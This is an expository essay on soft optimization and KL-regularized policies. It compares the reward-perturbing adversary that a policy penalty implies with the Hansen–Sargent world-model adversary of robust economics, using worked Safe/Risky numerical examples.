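# Reward uncertainty and world-model uncertainty in robust readings of soft optimization

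## Soft optimization and the claim that it guards against the worst case

Soft optimization means favouring actions with high reward without always taking the highest-scoring one. A soft optimizer usually starts from some ordinary way of acting and departs from it only as far as the extra reward justifies. The technique is used in reinforcement learning and control theory, and economists use a closely related one. Some people use it because finding the best action takes too much computation, others because they trust the ordinary way of acting more than they trust the score. Many also believe that it protects an agent when things turn out worse than the agent expected. Theorems support this belief, but only for some of the ways things can turn out worse.

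### A two-action example

An agent has two actions, Safe and Risky. Safe pays 1 for certain. Risky pays 3 with probability 0.8 and −3 with probability 0.2, so its mean payoff is 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8. The *reward*, r, is the score the agent assigns to each action, which here is the expected payoff, 1 for Safe and 1.8 for Risky. The *world model*, q, is the agent's probabilities for what follows each action, here 0.8 and 0.2 for Risky's two payoffs. The *policy*, π, is the agent's probability distribution over the two actions, and the *reference policy*, π0, is the distribution it stays near. Here π0 gives each action probability 0.5, for an expected reward of 1.4.

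An ordinary maximizer ignores the coin and plays Risky every time, because each percentage point of probability moved from Safe to Risky adds the same 0.008 to the expected reward. Ortega and Lee (2014) show in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that this holds generally. Expected utility is linear in the policy, so some deterministic policy is always among the best. An agent has a reason to mix only if its objective is nonlinear in the policy.

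The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which economists call relative entropy. It is the expected log ratio of two distributions:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(a) log [π(a) / π0(a)]

Suppose the agent plays Risky 80% of the time. Using natural logarithms, its divergence from the coin is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193. The coin itself scores zero, and playing Risky every time scores log 2, about 0.693. The order of the distributions matters, so the divergence isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. With the coin first and the 80/20 policy second, it is 0.223. The divergence also rises steeply when the first distribution puts weight where the second has hardly any. QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty*, a lecture on preferences under uncertainty, computes a value of 3.82 for a move from probabilities of 1% and 99% to probabilities of 90% and 10%. The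 divergence is infinite if the agent gives any probability to an action that the reference policy never takes, so the soft optimizer never takes such an action.

KL-regularized policy optimization maximizes expected reward minus a multiple of this divergence:

Σ π(a) r(a) − τ KL(π‖π0)

The weight on the policy penalty is τ. With τ = 1, playing Risky every time scores 1.8 − 0.693 = 1.107, which is worse than the coin's 1.4. The 80/20 policy scores 1.64 − 0.193 = 1.447, which is better than both. In general, the best policy's probabilities are the reference probabilities multiplied by e^(r/τ) and rescaled to sum to one. This policy approaches the ordinary maximizer as τ shrinks toward zero and the reference policy as τ grows. Ortega and Lee write the weight as 1/β, so a large β corresponds to a small τ here.

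*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes a procedure that produces exactly this policy. The agent draws a candidate from the reference distribution and accepts it with a probability that falls off exponentially with the candidate's shortfall from a target utility. If it rejects the candidate, it draws again. The agent doesn't have to examine every option, which is useful when there are as many as the million in the paper's simulation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) applies its version of the objective to a distribution over whole policies rather than individual options.

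*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) points out that when the reference policy gives every action the same probability, as the coin does, the KL penalty differs from a bonus for entropy (unpredictability) only by a constant. Much of the literature concerns "maximum entropy" reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error and earns extra reward for acting unpredictably. Results about that bonus therefore also apply to soft optimization with a reference policy that treats all actions equally.

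### Risk, ambiguity and the maxmin rule

Economists since Frank Knight (1921) have distinguished *risk* from *ambiguity*. Under risk, the agent knows the probabilities but not what will happen. If Risky is a roulette wheel with four winning slots in five, the agent faces only risk. Under ambiguity, the agent is unsure of the probabilities themselves. The 80/20 split might be a guess from a few trials, for example. QuantEcon's lecture ties dislike of risk to the curvature of the utility function, while dislike of ambiguity requires the agent to consider more than one probability distribution.

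Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment shows the difference. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red. Urn B holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. A bet pays $100 if the ball drawn is the chosen colour. People tend to be indifferent between black and red within either urn, yet prefer betting on A to betting on B. No single probability for urn B fits these preferences. Someone who prefers to bet on black from A rather than black from B must give black in B a chance below one half. The same is true for red, so the two chances would sum to less than one.

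The answer that Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave is to let the person hold a whole set C of probability distributions and value each act f by its worst expected utility over that set:

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

Suppose someone thinks urn B holds between 40 and 60 black balls, and values every dollar equally. The worst case for a bet on either color is that urn B holds only 40 balls of that color, so a bet on black or red is worth $40, against $50 for a bet on urn A. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences meet a short list of conditions exactly when the person chooses by this rule for some set C.

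Their condition of "uncertainty aversion" requires a mixture of two equally good acts to be at least as good as either. A half-and-half mixture of betting on black and betting on red from urn B wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains, so it is worth $50, while each bet alone is worth $40. Mixing helps here because each bet does badly when the urn's contents favor the other. Soft optimizers also randomize, but a coin toss between Safe and Risky does not hedge in this way, because Safe pays 1 whatever the truth about Risky.

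### Robust to error in what?

The claim is that a KL penalty on the policy makes an agent robust, or even averse to ambiguity. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) makes a broad version of this claim, that maximum entropy training yields policies robust to some disturbances in both the reward and the dynamics (how the world responds to actions). In their example, a robot learns to push a puck to a goal and then meets a barrier absent from training. The ordinary policy always takes one route and almost always hits the barrier. The maximum entropy policy takes many different routes, some of which still reach the goal. Brekelmans and colleagues describe the benefit more narrowly, as a hedge against worst-case changes to the reward. Ortega and colleagues say their version of the objective captures "model uncertainty".

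These papers study close relatives of one penalty but give different guarantees. A robustness guarantee holds for a particular collection of altered rewards or altered world models, its *robust set*, so a claim of robustness is incomplete unless it specifies that set. Both kinds of error are possible in the running example. The true odds behind Risky might be 60/40, in which case its mean payoff is 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6 and Safe is the better action. Or the odds might be right but the score might leave out a cost of 1.2 that Risky incurs every time, which also brings the mean to 0.6. More trials of Risky would expose the wrong odds, but no record of wins and losses would reveal the missing cost.

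It is easy to overlook that the worst-case guarantee for soft optimization doesn't cover uncertainty in the world model, because a search for "KL" and "robust" returns papers about several kinds of uncertainty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) introduces robust reinforcement learning as covering uncertainty in the reward "and/or transition dynamics", but then cites a result about regularized problems that covers only uncertain rewards. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) uses a KL penalty with weight τ, but the penalty is on an adversary that alters the world, and the divergence is between the altered world and the nominal one. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) also find that a KL penalty improves robustness, but they study corrupted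 inputs to the agent, and their divergence compares the agent's normal policy with its worst-case policy.

There is good reason to doubt that protection against one kind of error automatically extends to another. Eysenbach and Levine get their guarantee for changed dynamics only by training on a different, pessimistic reward. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that entropy bonuses exactly match worst-case problems over rewards, and proves that they cannot do so for worst-case problems over transition probabilities. It also qualifies the puck example by pointing out that a large obstacle across the one high-reward path can make an agent with a policy-entropy bonus fail badly, because the agent's randomness tends to cluster around that path.

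### Convex duality

Convex duality links a penalty to an opponent. The curve x², for example, is the upper edge of all its tangent lines, so its height at any point is the largest value an opponent can reach by choosing a slope s, after subtracting s²/4: x² = max over s of (sx − s²/4). At x = 3, a slope of 4 gives 12 − 4 = 8, and a slope of 6 gives 18 − 9 = 9, which is the maximum and the true height. A convex penalty thus equals a linear term whose slope an opponent chooses, minus an amount that depends on that slope.

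The same works for a penalty on a policy, with one slope per action:

τ KL(π‖π0) = max over Δ of [ Σ π(a) Δ(a) − price(Δ) ]

Subtracting this from the expected reward turns each r(a) into r(a) − Δ(a). The opponent now alters the reward, and its alterations count against it. With no penalty there is no opponent, a case Ortega and Lee describe as an adversary without power to change the utilities.

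Expected payoff is the sum of each probability times its payoff, so it is linear in the probabilities when the payoffs are fixed, and linear in the payoffs when the probabilities are fixed. If the objective is made curved in the probabilities, duality introduces an opponent who chooses the payoffs, and if it is made curved in the payoffs, the opponent chooses the probabilities. In the example, the policy's probabilities are paired with the rewards 1 and 1.8, and the world model's probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, are paired with the payoffs 3 and −3. A KL penalty on the policy makes the objective curved in the policy's probabilities, so the opponent chooses the rewards. The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent work on the second pairing. In the rule they call multiplier preferences, an opponent changes the world model's probabilities and is penalized according to their KL divergence from q.

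The same principle holds for longer tasks. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) uses the fact that expected return is linear in the visitation distribution, which describes how often the agent takes each action in each situation, to show that a convex penalty on that distribution is again equivalent to an adversary that changes the rewards.

### How the two ideas came to share a name

Ortega and Lee call the penalized objective the "free energy", a term from statistical mechanics. In their introduction they list its many sources, including maximum entropy methods in physics, linearly solvable control problems, and limits on how fast a robot's policy may change. They also list Hansen and Sargent's 2008 book *Robustness*, in which economists adopted robust control to deal with misspecified models. They don't mention in the list that the economists' probabilities describe the world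 rather than the agent's choices.

The grouping has a real mathematical basis. The free energy at its optimum equals

(1/β) log Σ p0(x) e^(βU(x))

where U is utility and p0 the baseline distribution. As β runs from large positive values through zero to large negative ones, this moves from the maximum of U through its plain average to its minimum. QuantEcon's lecture gives the value of an act under multiplier preferences as −θ log Σ π_i e^(−u_i/θ), in which π_i is the baseline probability of state i and θ is the weight on the opponent's divergence. Put β = −1/θ and the expressions coincide. For a soft optimizer, however, β is positive and p0 is a reference policy over actions. For Hansen and Sargent β is negative and p0 is a world model over outcomes.

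Ortega and colleagues treat that difference as irrelevant to planning, because only each step's contribution to the objective matters, whoever takes the step. That is enough for computing the value of a decision tree, but not for identifying which mistakes the tree guards against, as their own treatment of Ellsberg's puzzle shows. Their tree has a node for the unknown urn's contents, with a uniform prior over its 101 possible mixtures. They give that node a negative β, so that an adversary shifts probability towards the bad mixtures, and the agent then favours the known urn. With β near zero at that node, the mixtures average out to an even chance of either colour, and the agent has no reason to prefer one urn, however softly it chooses between them.

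## The adversary who distorts beliefs about the world

In Hansen and Sargent's version, the adversary works on the world model. The agent has a best guess, q, about how the world behaves, but doesn't fully trust it. So it asks how each act would turn out if the truth were some other distribution p, and takes p less seriously the further it lies from q. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, writes the value of an act f under this rule as

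V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + θ KL(p‖q) }

An act fixes a consequence for every state of the world, and u is the utility of that consequence. Strzalecki describes the rule as a game with two moves. The agent picks an act without knowing the true probabilities. Then "Nature" picks p to minimize the agent's expected utility plus a penalty of θ for each unit of divergence from q. A small θ allows larger distortions, which suits an agent with little confidence in q. As θ goes to infinity, Nature's best choice of p approaches q, and the agent maximizes expected utility under q.

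Both players use the same u, so nature can make a loss more likely but can't make it larger or change what the agent cares about. Nature also can't introduce an outcome that q rules out, because the divergence would then be infinite. An agent can use the rule without believing that the world is hostile. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) treats the malevolent player as a tool for finding out how fragile a plan is.

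### Solving nature's problem

Write u(s) for the utility of the chosen act in state s. Nature minimizes

Σ p(s) u(s) + θ Σ p(s) log[p(s)/q(s)]

subject to the probabilities summing to one. Attach a Lagrange multiplier η to that condition and set the derivative with respect to p(s) to zero:

u(s) + θ log[p(s)/q(s)] + θ + η = 0

Only the first two terms vary from state to state, so p(s)/q(s) has to be proportional to e^(−u(s)/θ). Rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one gives the worst-case model:

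p*(s) = q(s) e^(−u(s)/θ) / Z, where Z = E_q[e^(−u/θ)]

The objective is convex in p, so this is the minimum. To find the value, take logs: log[p*(s)/q(s)] = −u(s)/θ − log Z. Averaging over p* and multiplying by θ gives a penalty of −E_p*[u] − θ log Z. Adding the expected utility E_p*[u] cancels the first term and leaves

V(f) = −θ log E_q[e^(−u(f)/θ)]

Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, reach the same two formulas and compare the tilt to Murphy's law, because the worse an outcome is, the more nature inflates its probability. They also note that the rule ranks acts as a more risk-averse agent who trusted q would.

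The same algebra yields a guarantee. For any p whatever,

E_p[u] + θ KL(p‖q) = V + θ KL(p‖p*)

and the last term is never negative. So the agent's true expected utility can fall below V by at most θ times the divergence of the true probabilities from q. Andrews, Li and Shang (2026), in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, give the corresponding bound for a wider family of rules. They study statistical estimation and count losses rather than utilities, so their signs are reversed and their adversary maximizes.

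### Safe and Risky when nature sets the odds

Take utility to be the payoff itself. Risky's two payoffs, 3 and −3, differ by 6, so nature multiplies the odds of losing by e^(6/θ). At θ = 1 this factor is about 403, and odds of 1 to 4 become about 101 to 1. The value of Risky is then

−log(0.8 e^(−3) + 0.2 e^3) = −log(0.040 + 4.017) = −1.40

The same calculation for other values of θ gives:

| θ | Worst-case chance of losing | Expected payoff at those odds | Penalty nature pays | Value of Risky |
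|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | −2.94 | 1.54 | −1.40 |
| 4 | 0.53 | −0.17 | 1.06 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.82 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 1.49 | 0.16 | 1.65 |
| ∞ | 0.20 | 1.80 | 0 | 1.80 |

Safe yields 1 whether Risky would have won or lost. Nature gains nothing by changing the odds, so it leaves q unchanged, and Safe has value 1 at every θ. The agent therefore chooses Safe at θ = 4 and Risky at θ = 5. The switch occurs at θ ≈ 4.49, where the value of Risky equals 1.

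The value of Risky is its expected payoff under the worst-case model plus a penalty. At the switching point, nature sets the chance of losing at 0.49, so the expected payoff contributes only 0.07 and the penalty contributes the other 0.93. An agent that looked only at the expected payoff would reject Risky once the chance of losing passed one third, where the mean drops below 1. The penalty keeps Risky competitive past that point because it discounts scenarios far from q.

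We can check the guarantee with the 60/40 odds considered earlier. Their divergence from 80/20 is 0.105, so at θ = 5 Risky's mean should be at least 1.09 − 5 × 0.105 = 0.57. The true mean is 0.6.

Nature moves second, so its distortion depends on the act. This matters more when different acts do badly in different states, as in Ellsberg's urn B. Suppose q gives each colour a half chance, utility is measured in dollars and θ = 100. If the agent makes a $100 bet on either colour, nature lowers the chance of that colour to 0.27. Each bet is then worth about $38, while a bet on urn A is still worth $50, because the agent knows those odds and nature cannot change them. Strzalecki notes that multiplier preferences can reproduce Ellsberg's pattern of choices.

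### Charging nature or giving it a budget

Hansen and Sargent also use a version without a price. Nature can pick any p within a fixed divergence η of q, at no cost:

V(f) = min of E_p[u(f)] over all p with KL(p‖q) ≤ η

These are *constraint preferences*, a case of Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule in which the set of distributions is a KL ball around q. Hansen and colleagues see an advantage in using a ball because it needs only one model and a radius, while the maxmin rule leaves the source of its set unspecified.

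In the example, Risky's mean falls to 1 when the chance of losing reaches one third, which has a divergence of 0.049 from q. An agent with constraint preferences picks Risky if η is below 0.049 and Safe if it is above.

The two versions are closely related. Hansen and colleagues show that every constraint problem has a θ for which the penalty problem has the same solution, so one can read θ as the Lagrange multiplier on nature's constraint. To find a matching η for a given θ, they assume that the value is the same whichever player commits first. That assumption usually holds when the agent has a continuous range of acts and concave utility, as when it decides how much to save.

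When the agent can only choose Safe or Risky outright, converting a θ into an η by reading off the divergence of nature's response may not preserve the agent's choice. At θ = 5 the agent picks Risky, and nature's response has a divergence of 0.163. If nature instead has a free budget of 0.163, Risky's worst mean is 0.28, so the agent picks Safe. The order of moves matters here, since the game is worth 1.09 to the agent if it commits first and 1.24 if nature does.

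Most applications use the penalty version because, according to Strzalecki, it is easier to work with. This advantage is larger over many periods, since the players don't have to keep track of how much nature has left to spend, as they do in the budget version. Hansen and colleagues add a variable to the budget version to track this, which they call "continuation entropy".

Hansen and Sargent (2022), in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, raise a further difficulty with using sets of models in repeated decisions. Under the maxmin rule, a plan that looks best today may not look best tomorrow, even if nothing unexpected happens. The standard fix is to enlarge the set until the plans agree. But enlarging a KL ball adds so many implausible models that the decision problem can become degenerate, so Hansen and Sargent use a penalty instead.

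### Where both rules sit

Both versions belong to a family that Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, characterized. *Variational preferences* value an act by

V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + c(p) }

where c is a convex cost whose lowest value is zero. In Maccheroni and colleagues' reading, u represents the agent's attitude to risk and c its attitude to ambiguity. Setting c(p) = θ KL(p‖q) gives multiplier preferences. A cost of zero inside some set and infinity outside it gives the maxmin rule, with constraint preferences as the case where the set is a KL ball. If only q is free and everything else costs infinity, the agent maximizes ordinary expected utility. Lowering c makes nature's moves cheaper, so it describes an agent more averse to ambiguity.

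The penalty and constraint versions respond differently to a coin toss. Suppose the agent gets the payoff of its chosen action if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and nature can't change the coin's odds. Under constraint preferences, the coin halves every value, so the ranking of actions stays the same. Under multiplier preferences with θ = 4, the ranking flips. Safe beats Risky by 1 to 0.89 without the coin, but Risky beats Safe by 0.69 to 0.5 with it. This happens because the coin halves what nature gains from any given distortion but leaves the penalty for that distortion unchanged.

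Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom of "certainty independence" rules out the flip. Andrews and colleagues use a version of that axiom to single out constraint preferences within their framework. Maccheroni and colleagues adopt a weaker axiom, which requires only that changing the tails payoff from 0 to another sure amount not reverse a ranking. Multiplier preferences satisfy this weaker axiom because a tails payoff of r adds r/2 to the value of both actions. The flip seems reasonable for an agent that worries more about errors in its model when more depends on them.

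Strzalecki proves that multiplier preferences are the only variational preferences that satisfy Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. The principle is that if two acts have the same consequences whenever some event occurs, the choice between them shouldn't depend on what those consequences are. Andrews and colleagues give the example of a researcher who tests whether an experiment ran properly and, if the experiment passes, uses one of two estimators. Which estimator is better shouldn't depend on what the researcher plans to do if the experiment fails the test. The principle involves no logarithms or divergences, so it is a better argument for KL than convenience.

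Other divergences lead to different choices. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) includes a quadratic divergence, which values an act at its mean minus its variance divided by 2θ, as long as the variance isn't too large relative to θ. Risky has a variance of 5.76, so at θ = 4 it is worth 1.8 − 0.72 = 1.08 and the agent picks it. With KL and the same θ, the agent picks Safe, so a value of θ means little unless the divergence is also specified.

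### A list of models, all of them possibly wrong

So far the agent has started from a single q. Hansen and Sargent came to think that this lumps together different kinds of doubt, and their 2022 paper distinguishes two, both separate from ordinary risk. *Ambiguity*, in their narrower use of the word, is not knowing which model on a list is best. *Misspecification* is the suspicion that every model on the list is wrong.

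They call the models on the list "structured" because someone had a reason for including each one. A government setting climate policy, for example, might have a handful of competing climate models. "Unstructured" models have no such rationale and need only be statistically close to one on the list. Hansen and Sargent's earlier work put rival theories and unstructured perturbations together in one set of models near a single baseline.

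Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, the published version of the 2021 paper, supply axioms for a rule that keeps the two fears apart. With a KL penalty and a list Q, the rule is

V(f) = min over q in Q of { −θ log E_q[e^(−u(f)/θ)] }

The agent calculates the multiplier value under each model in the list Q and takes the lowest. The unstructured models form a "protective belt" around the list. As θ goes to infinity, the belt disappears and the agent applies the maxmin rule to Q.

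Suppose the agent has three models of Risky, which put the chance of losing at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3:

| Chance of losing in the model | Mean payoff of Risky | Value of Risky at θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 1.96 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.09 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.36 |

An agent averse only to ambiguity values Risky at its lowest mean, 1.2, and picks it. An agent that has only the middle model and is averse to misspecification values Risky at 1.09 and also picks it. Only an agent averse to both picks Safe, because it values Risky at 0.36.

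Every model on the list gives Risky a higher mean than Safe, yet the agent turns it down. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues call an agent "misspecification neutral" if it always prefers an act that has a higher mean under every listed model. They prove that, within their framework, only agents who use the plain maxmin rule are neutral. Their axioms describe two rankings. A "mental" ranking puts one act above another only if it has the higher multiplier value under every listed model. It can't rank Risky against Safe here, because Risky's multiplier value is more than 1 under two of the models and less than 1 under the third. The agent still has to choose, and a "behavioural" ranking puts the sure payoff first.

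In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent offer a less severe alternative to taking the worst model on the list. The agent puts prior weights on the models, and nature incurs one penalty for distorting a model and another for distorting the weights. With equal weights on the three models and both penalties set at 5, Risky is worth 1.09. This equals the value under a single model with a 0.2 chance of losing, because equal penalties act as one. If the penalty for distorting the weights is lowered to 1, Risky's value falls to 0.94, so the agent picks Safe. Hansen and Sargent see little reason to measure both kinds of doubt with a single divergence.

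The two fears also make an agent sensitive to different features of a problem. In one of Hansen and Sargent's examples, utility is γ0 + γ1w, where w is a normally distributed shock. An agent that doubts only its prior weights considers how the mean of w differs between models but ignores how much w varies within each one. An agent that has a single model, in which w has standard deviation σ, and fears that this model is misspecified subtracts (γ1σ)²/2θ from its expected utility, even if it has no rival model in mind.

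They also reinterpret the axioms that others proposed for multiplier preferences. In a statistical problem, a "state of the world" can be an unknown parameter that picks out one model from a family. In that case, the adversary in those axioms changes the agent's prior over the parameter but leaves each model unchanged. Read this way, the axioms describe doubt about the prior, whereas Hansen and Sargent first proposed the rule out of concern about misspecified models. So even when the adversary distorts beliefs, we need to know what q is a distribution over to tell what the agent is guarding against.

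### Trusting part of a model

A KL penalty on its own treats all errors alike, apart from how far they lie from q. Andrews and colleagues propose *constrained multiplier preferences* for people who trust some parts of a model more than others. Nature has to stay within a set of distributions P and also has to pay for divergence:

V(f) = min over p in P of { E_p[u(f)] + θ KL(p‖q) }

In their example, two teams run an experiment, and the researcher trusts the first team but suspects that the second may have departed from the protocol. Constraint preferences could fix the distribution of the first team's data and leave the second team's free, but they would then treat wholesale fabrication as no less plausible than faithful work. With the penalty added, nature can still alter the second team's data, but larger departures incur larger penalties.

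Combining the penalty with the limit can make the agent less cautious than using either alone. Suppose θ = 4 and the agent is sure that Risky loses at most 40% of the time. With only the penalty, nature would set the chance of losing at 0.53, and Risky would be worth 0.89. With only the limit, nature would set it at 0.4 without penalty, and Risky would be worth 0.6. In both cases the agent picks Safe. With both the penalty and the limit, nature sets the chance at 0.4 and the penalty adds 0.42 to Risky's value, bringing it to 1.02, so the agent picks Risky.

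Andrews and colleagues also give an axiom for the combined rule and a formula that stays manageable when P consists of restrictions on averages. Suppose the agent trusts that some quantity φ averages zero. Then the utility version of their formula is

V(f) = max over β of { −θ log E_q[e^(−u(f)/θ − βφ)] }

where β is a Lagrange multiplier that holds nature to the restriction. With no restriction, this reduces to the ordinary multiplier value.

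Fear of misspecification doesn't always change what the agent should do. Andrews and colleagues find that in large samples, with squared-error loss and no restrictions on nature, the best estimator is still maximum likelihood, the standard choice for a researcher who trusts the model completely. The same is true if the researcher trusts only the mean of certain sample averages. If the researcher also trusts their higher moments, the best estimator adds a linear correction.

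Hansen and Sargent report a similar result for forecasting. When the baseline model is normal and the forecaster minimizes squared error, nature increases the variance but not the conditional mean, so the forecast doesn't change. Risky is different because nature can lower its value below that of an alternative that nature can't affect.

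## The adversary who distorts the reward

The opponent behind a policy penalty changes the rewards, whereas Hansen and Sargent's nature changes the probabilities. The opponent subtracts an amount Δ(a) from the reward of each action a, so a negative Δ(a) raises the reward. It chooses these amounts knowing the agent's policy π, but not which action the agent will draw from π.

An opponent that could cut every reward would cut without end, so the game needs a limit. For a KL penalty with weight τ, the limit is

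Σ π0(a) e^(Δ(a)/τ) ≤ 1

If the adversary changes no rewards, the sum is exactly 1, so it can cut one action's reward only if it raises another's. When the reference policy is the coin, the raise must be larger than the cut, because increasing an exponent raises the exponential by more than an equal decrease lowers it. At τ = 1, cutting Risky's reward by 0.5 requires raising Safe's by at least 1.05.

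### From the penalty to the game

Within this limit, the most the adversary can take from a policy π is exactly the penalty, τ KL(π‖π0). To see why, take any Δ that respects the limit and call the sum C, so that C is at most 1. Dividing each term π0(a) e^(Δ(a)/τ) by C gives probabilities that sum to one. Call this distribution ρ. Solving for Δ(a) gives

Δ(a) = τ log[ρ(a)/π0(a)] + τ log C

The agent's expected loss is the average of Δ(a) under π. Splitting log(ρ/π0) into log(π/π0) − log(π/ρ) turns that average into

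Σ π(a) Δ(a) = τ KL(π‖π0) − τ KL(π‖ρ) + τ log C

A divergence is never negative and log C is never positive here, so the last two terms can only reduce the loss. They vanish when C = 1 and ρ = π, which makes the worst perturbation

Δ(a) = τ log[π(a)/π0(a)]

The adversary cuts the reward of whatever the agent does more often than the reference policy, and raises the reward of whatever it does less often. The penalized objective is therefore the agent's expected reward after the worst permitted change:

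Σ π(a) r(a) − τ KL(π‖π0) = min over Δ within the limit of Σ π(a) [r(a) − Δ(a)]

Replacing the limit with a penalty of τ log C on the adversary gives the same minimum. This penalty is the "price" in the duality formula given earlier.

The agent's best policy follows from the same trick. Let Z = Σ π0(a) e^(r(a)/τ) and π*(a) = π0(a) e^(r(a)/τ) / Z. Then r(a) = τ log[π*(a)/π0(a)] + τ log Z, and substituting this into the objective leaves

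τ log Z − τ KL(π‖π*)

The agent does best by playing π*, the exponentially reweighted reference policy, and the game is then worth V = τ log Z.

### Safe and Risky against this adversary

With τ = 1, the agent plays Risky with probability e^1.8/(e^1 + e^1.8) = 6.05/(2.72 + 6.05) = 0.69, and the game is worth log(4.38) = 1.478. The adversary cuts Risky's reward by log(0.69/0.5) = 0.322 and raises Safe's by 0.478, so both actions are then worth 1.478.

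Other policies provoke other responses:

| Chance of playing Risky | Risky's altered reward | Safe's altered reward | Agent's expected altered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 1.400 |
| 0.69 | 1.478 | 1.478 | 1.478 |
| 0.80 | 1.33 | 1.92 | 1.447 |
| 1.00 | 1.107 | no limit | 1.107 |

The last column matches the scores these policies earned when the objective was a reward minus a penalty. An agent that always plays Risky does badly because it never collects Safe's reward, so the adversary can raise that reward without limit and without benefiting the agent. This lets the adversary cut Risky's reward by almost log 2, or 0.693. If the agent flips a coin, the adversary gains nothing by changing the rewards and leaves them alone, but the agent sometimes passes up the better action. An agent that plays Risky 80% of the time plays it too often, because Safe is worth more than Risky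 after the adversary's changes.

The tie at 0.69 illustrates a general result. Ortega and Lee, who derived the game for a single decision, prove that the adversary's best response to the optimal policy always makes all actions equally good. The value is the same whichever side commits first, so we can assume the adversary does. The agent then plays only the actions with the highest altered reward. If some action fell short, the agent would never play it, and the adversary could raise that action's reward without limit and without losing anything. The action would then no longer fall short, so all actions must tie.

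Ties like this are typical of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing only its own strategy. A player that mixes several actions in equilibrium must be indifferent between them. The agent still can't choose any mixture it likes, because the adversary would respond to a different mixture with different cuts. The order of moves mattered under multiplier preferences at θ = 5 because the agent had to pick either Safe or Risky. Here the agent can mix, and the game is worth 1.478 in either order.

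Ortega and Lee restrain the adversary with an exponential penalty instead of a limit. The agent's best policy is the same, but the amount the adversary subtracts from each action's reward differs from τ log(π/π0) by τ log τ. The difference is zero at τ = 1 and about 5.5 at τ = 4. These amounts therefore show which actions the adversary targets, but not how large a reward error the agent can withstand.

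Changing τ changes how the adversary creates the tie. At τ = 0.25, it cuts Risky's reward by 0.16 and raises Safe's by 0.64, and the agent plays Risky 96% of the time. At τ = 4, it cuts Risky's reward by 0.38 and raises Safe's by 0.42, and the agent plays Risky 55% of the time.

### A sure payment in place of the gamble

If we replace Risky with an action that always gives a reward of 1.8, the agent still plays it 69% of the time, the adversary still cuts its reward by 0.322, and the value of the game is still 1.478. This is because the objective depends on an action's outcomes only through their mean. An action that gives 9 with probability 0.9 and −63 otherwise also has a mean of 1.8, so the soft optimizer would play it 69% of the time too.

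At θ = 4, an agent with multiplier preferences values the sure payment at 1.8, Risky at 0.89 and the wilder gamble at about −54, because wrong odds do more damage when the outcomes are further apart. The soft optimizer's adversary changes one number per action, and it can cut a sure payment as easily as a gamble.

### What the guarantee covers

For every perturbation within the limit, a policy π earns at least its own penalized score:

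Σ π(a) [r(a) − Δ(a)] ≥ Σ π(a) r(a) − τ KL(π‖π0)

Brekelmans and colleagues work out the robust set, which contains the altered rewards r − Δ for which this guarantee holds. They call the guarantee "zero-shot" because the agent needs no further training on the new reward. Suppose the true rewards are the altered ones from before, with Risky cut by 0.5 to 1.3 and Safe raised by 1.05 to 2.05. The policy that plays Risky 69% of the time earns 1.53 on average, above its guaranteed 1.478, while always playing Risky earns 1.3.

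The set leaves out an important kind of error, in which the true reward is lower than the score for some actions and higher for none. In the earlier case, the score omits a penalty of 1.2 each time the agent plays Risky, so the adversary would need to cut Risky's reward by 1.2 without raising any other reward. The sum is then 0.5 × 3.32 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.16, far over the limit. The 69% policy actually earns 0.72, about half the amount guaranteed for rewards inside the set. A larger τ wouldn't bring this error into the set, because a cut without a raise breaks the limit at every τ.

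This is because the limit forces the average of Δ under π0 to be zero or less. So the guarantee covers only errors that don't overstate the reference policy's average performance, and anyone relying on it has to trust that the score doesn't overstate it. The coin earns 1.4 according to the score, but only 0.8 once the missing cost is included.

A weaker bound holds outside the set. The identity for the agent's loss holds for any C, so when the sum C exceeds 1, the guarantee drops by τ log C. For the missing cost, log 2.16 is 0.77, so the 69% policy is guaranteed to earn at least 1.478 − 0.77 = 0.71. It earns 0.72, so the bound is tight here. But using the bound requires some idea of how large the missing cost is.

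The limit also prevents the adversary from cutting the reward of any one action a by more than τ log(1/π0(a)), however much it raises the rewards of the others. At τ = 1, this cap is 0.693 for Risky and 13.8 for an action that the reference policy takes once in a million times. The agent gets more protection against overrated actions when they are rare, but the protection grows only with the logarithm of their rarity.

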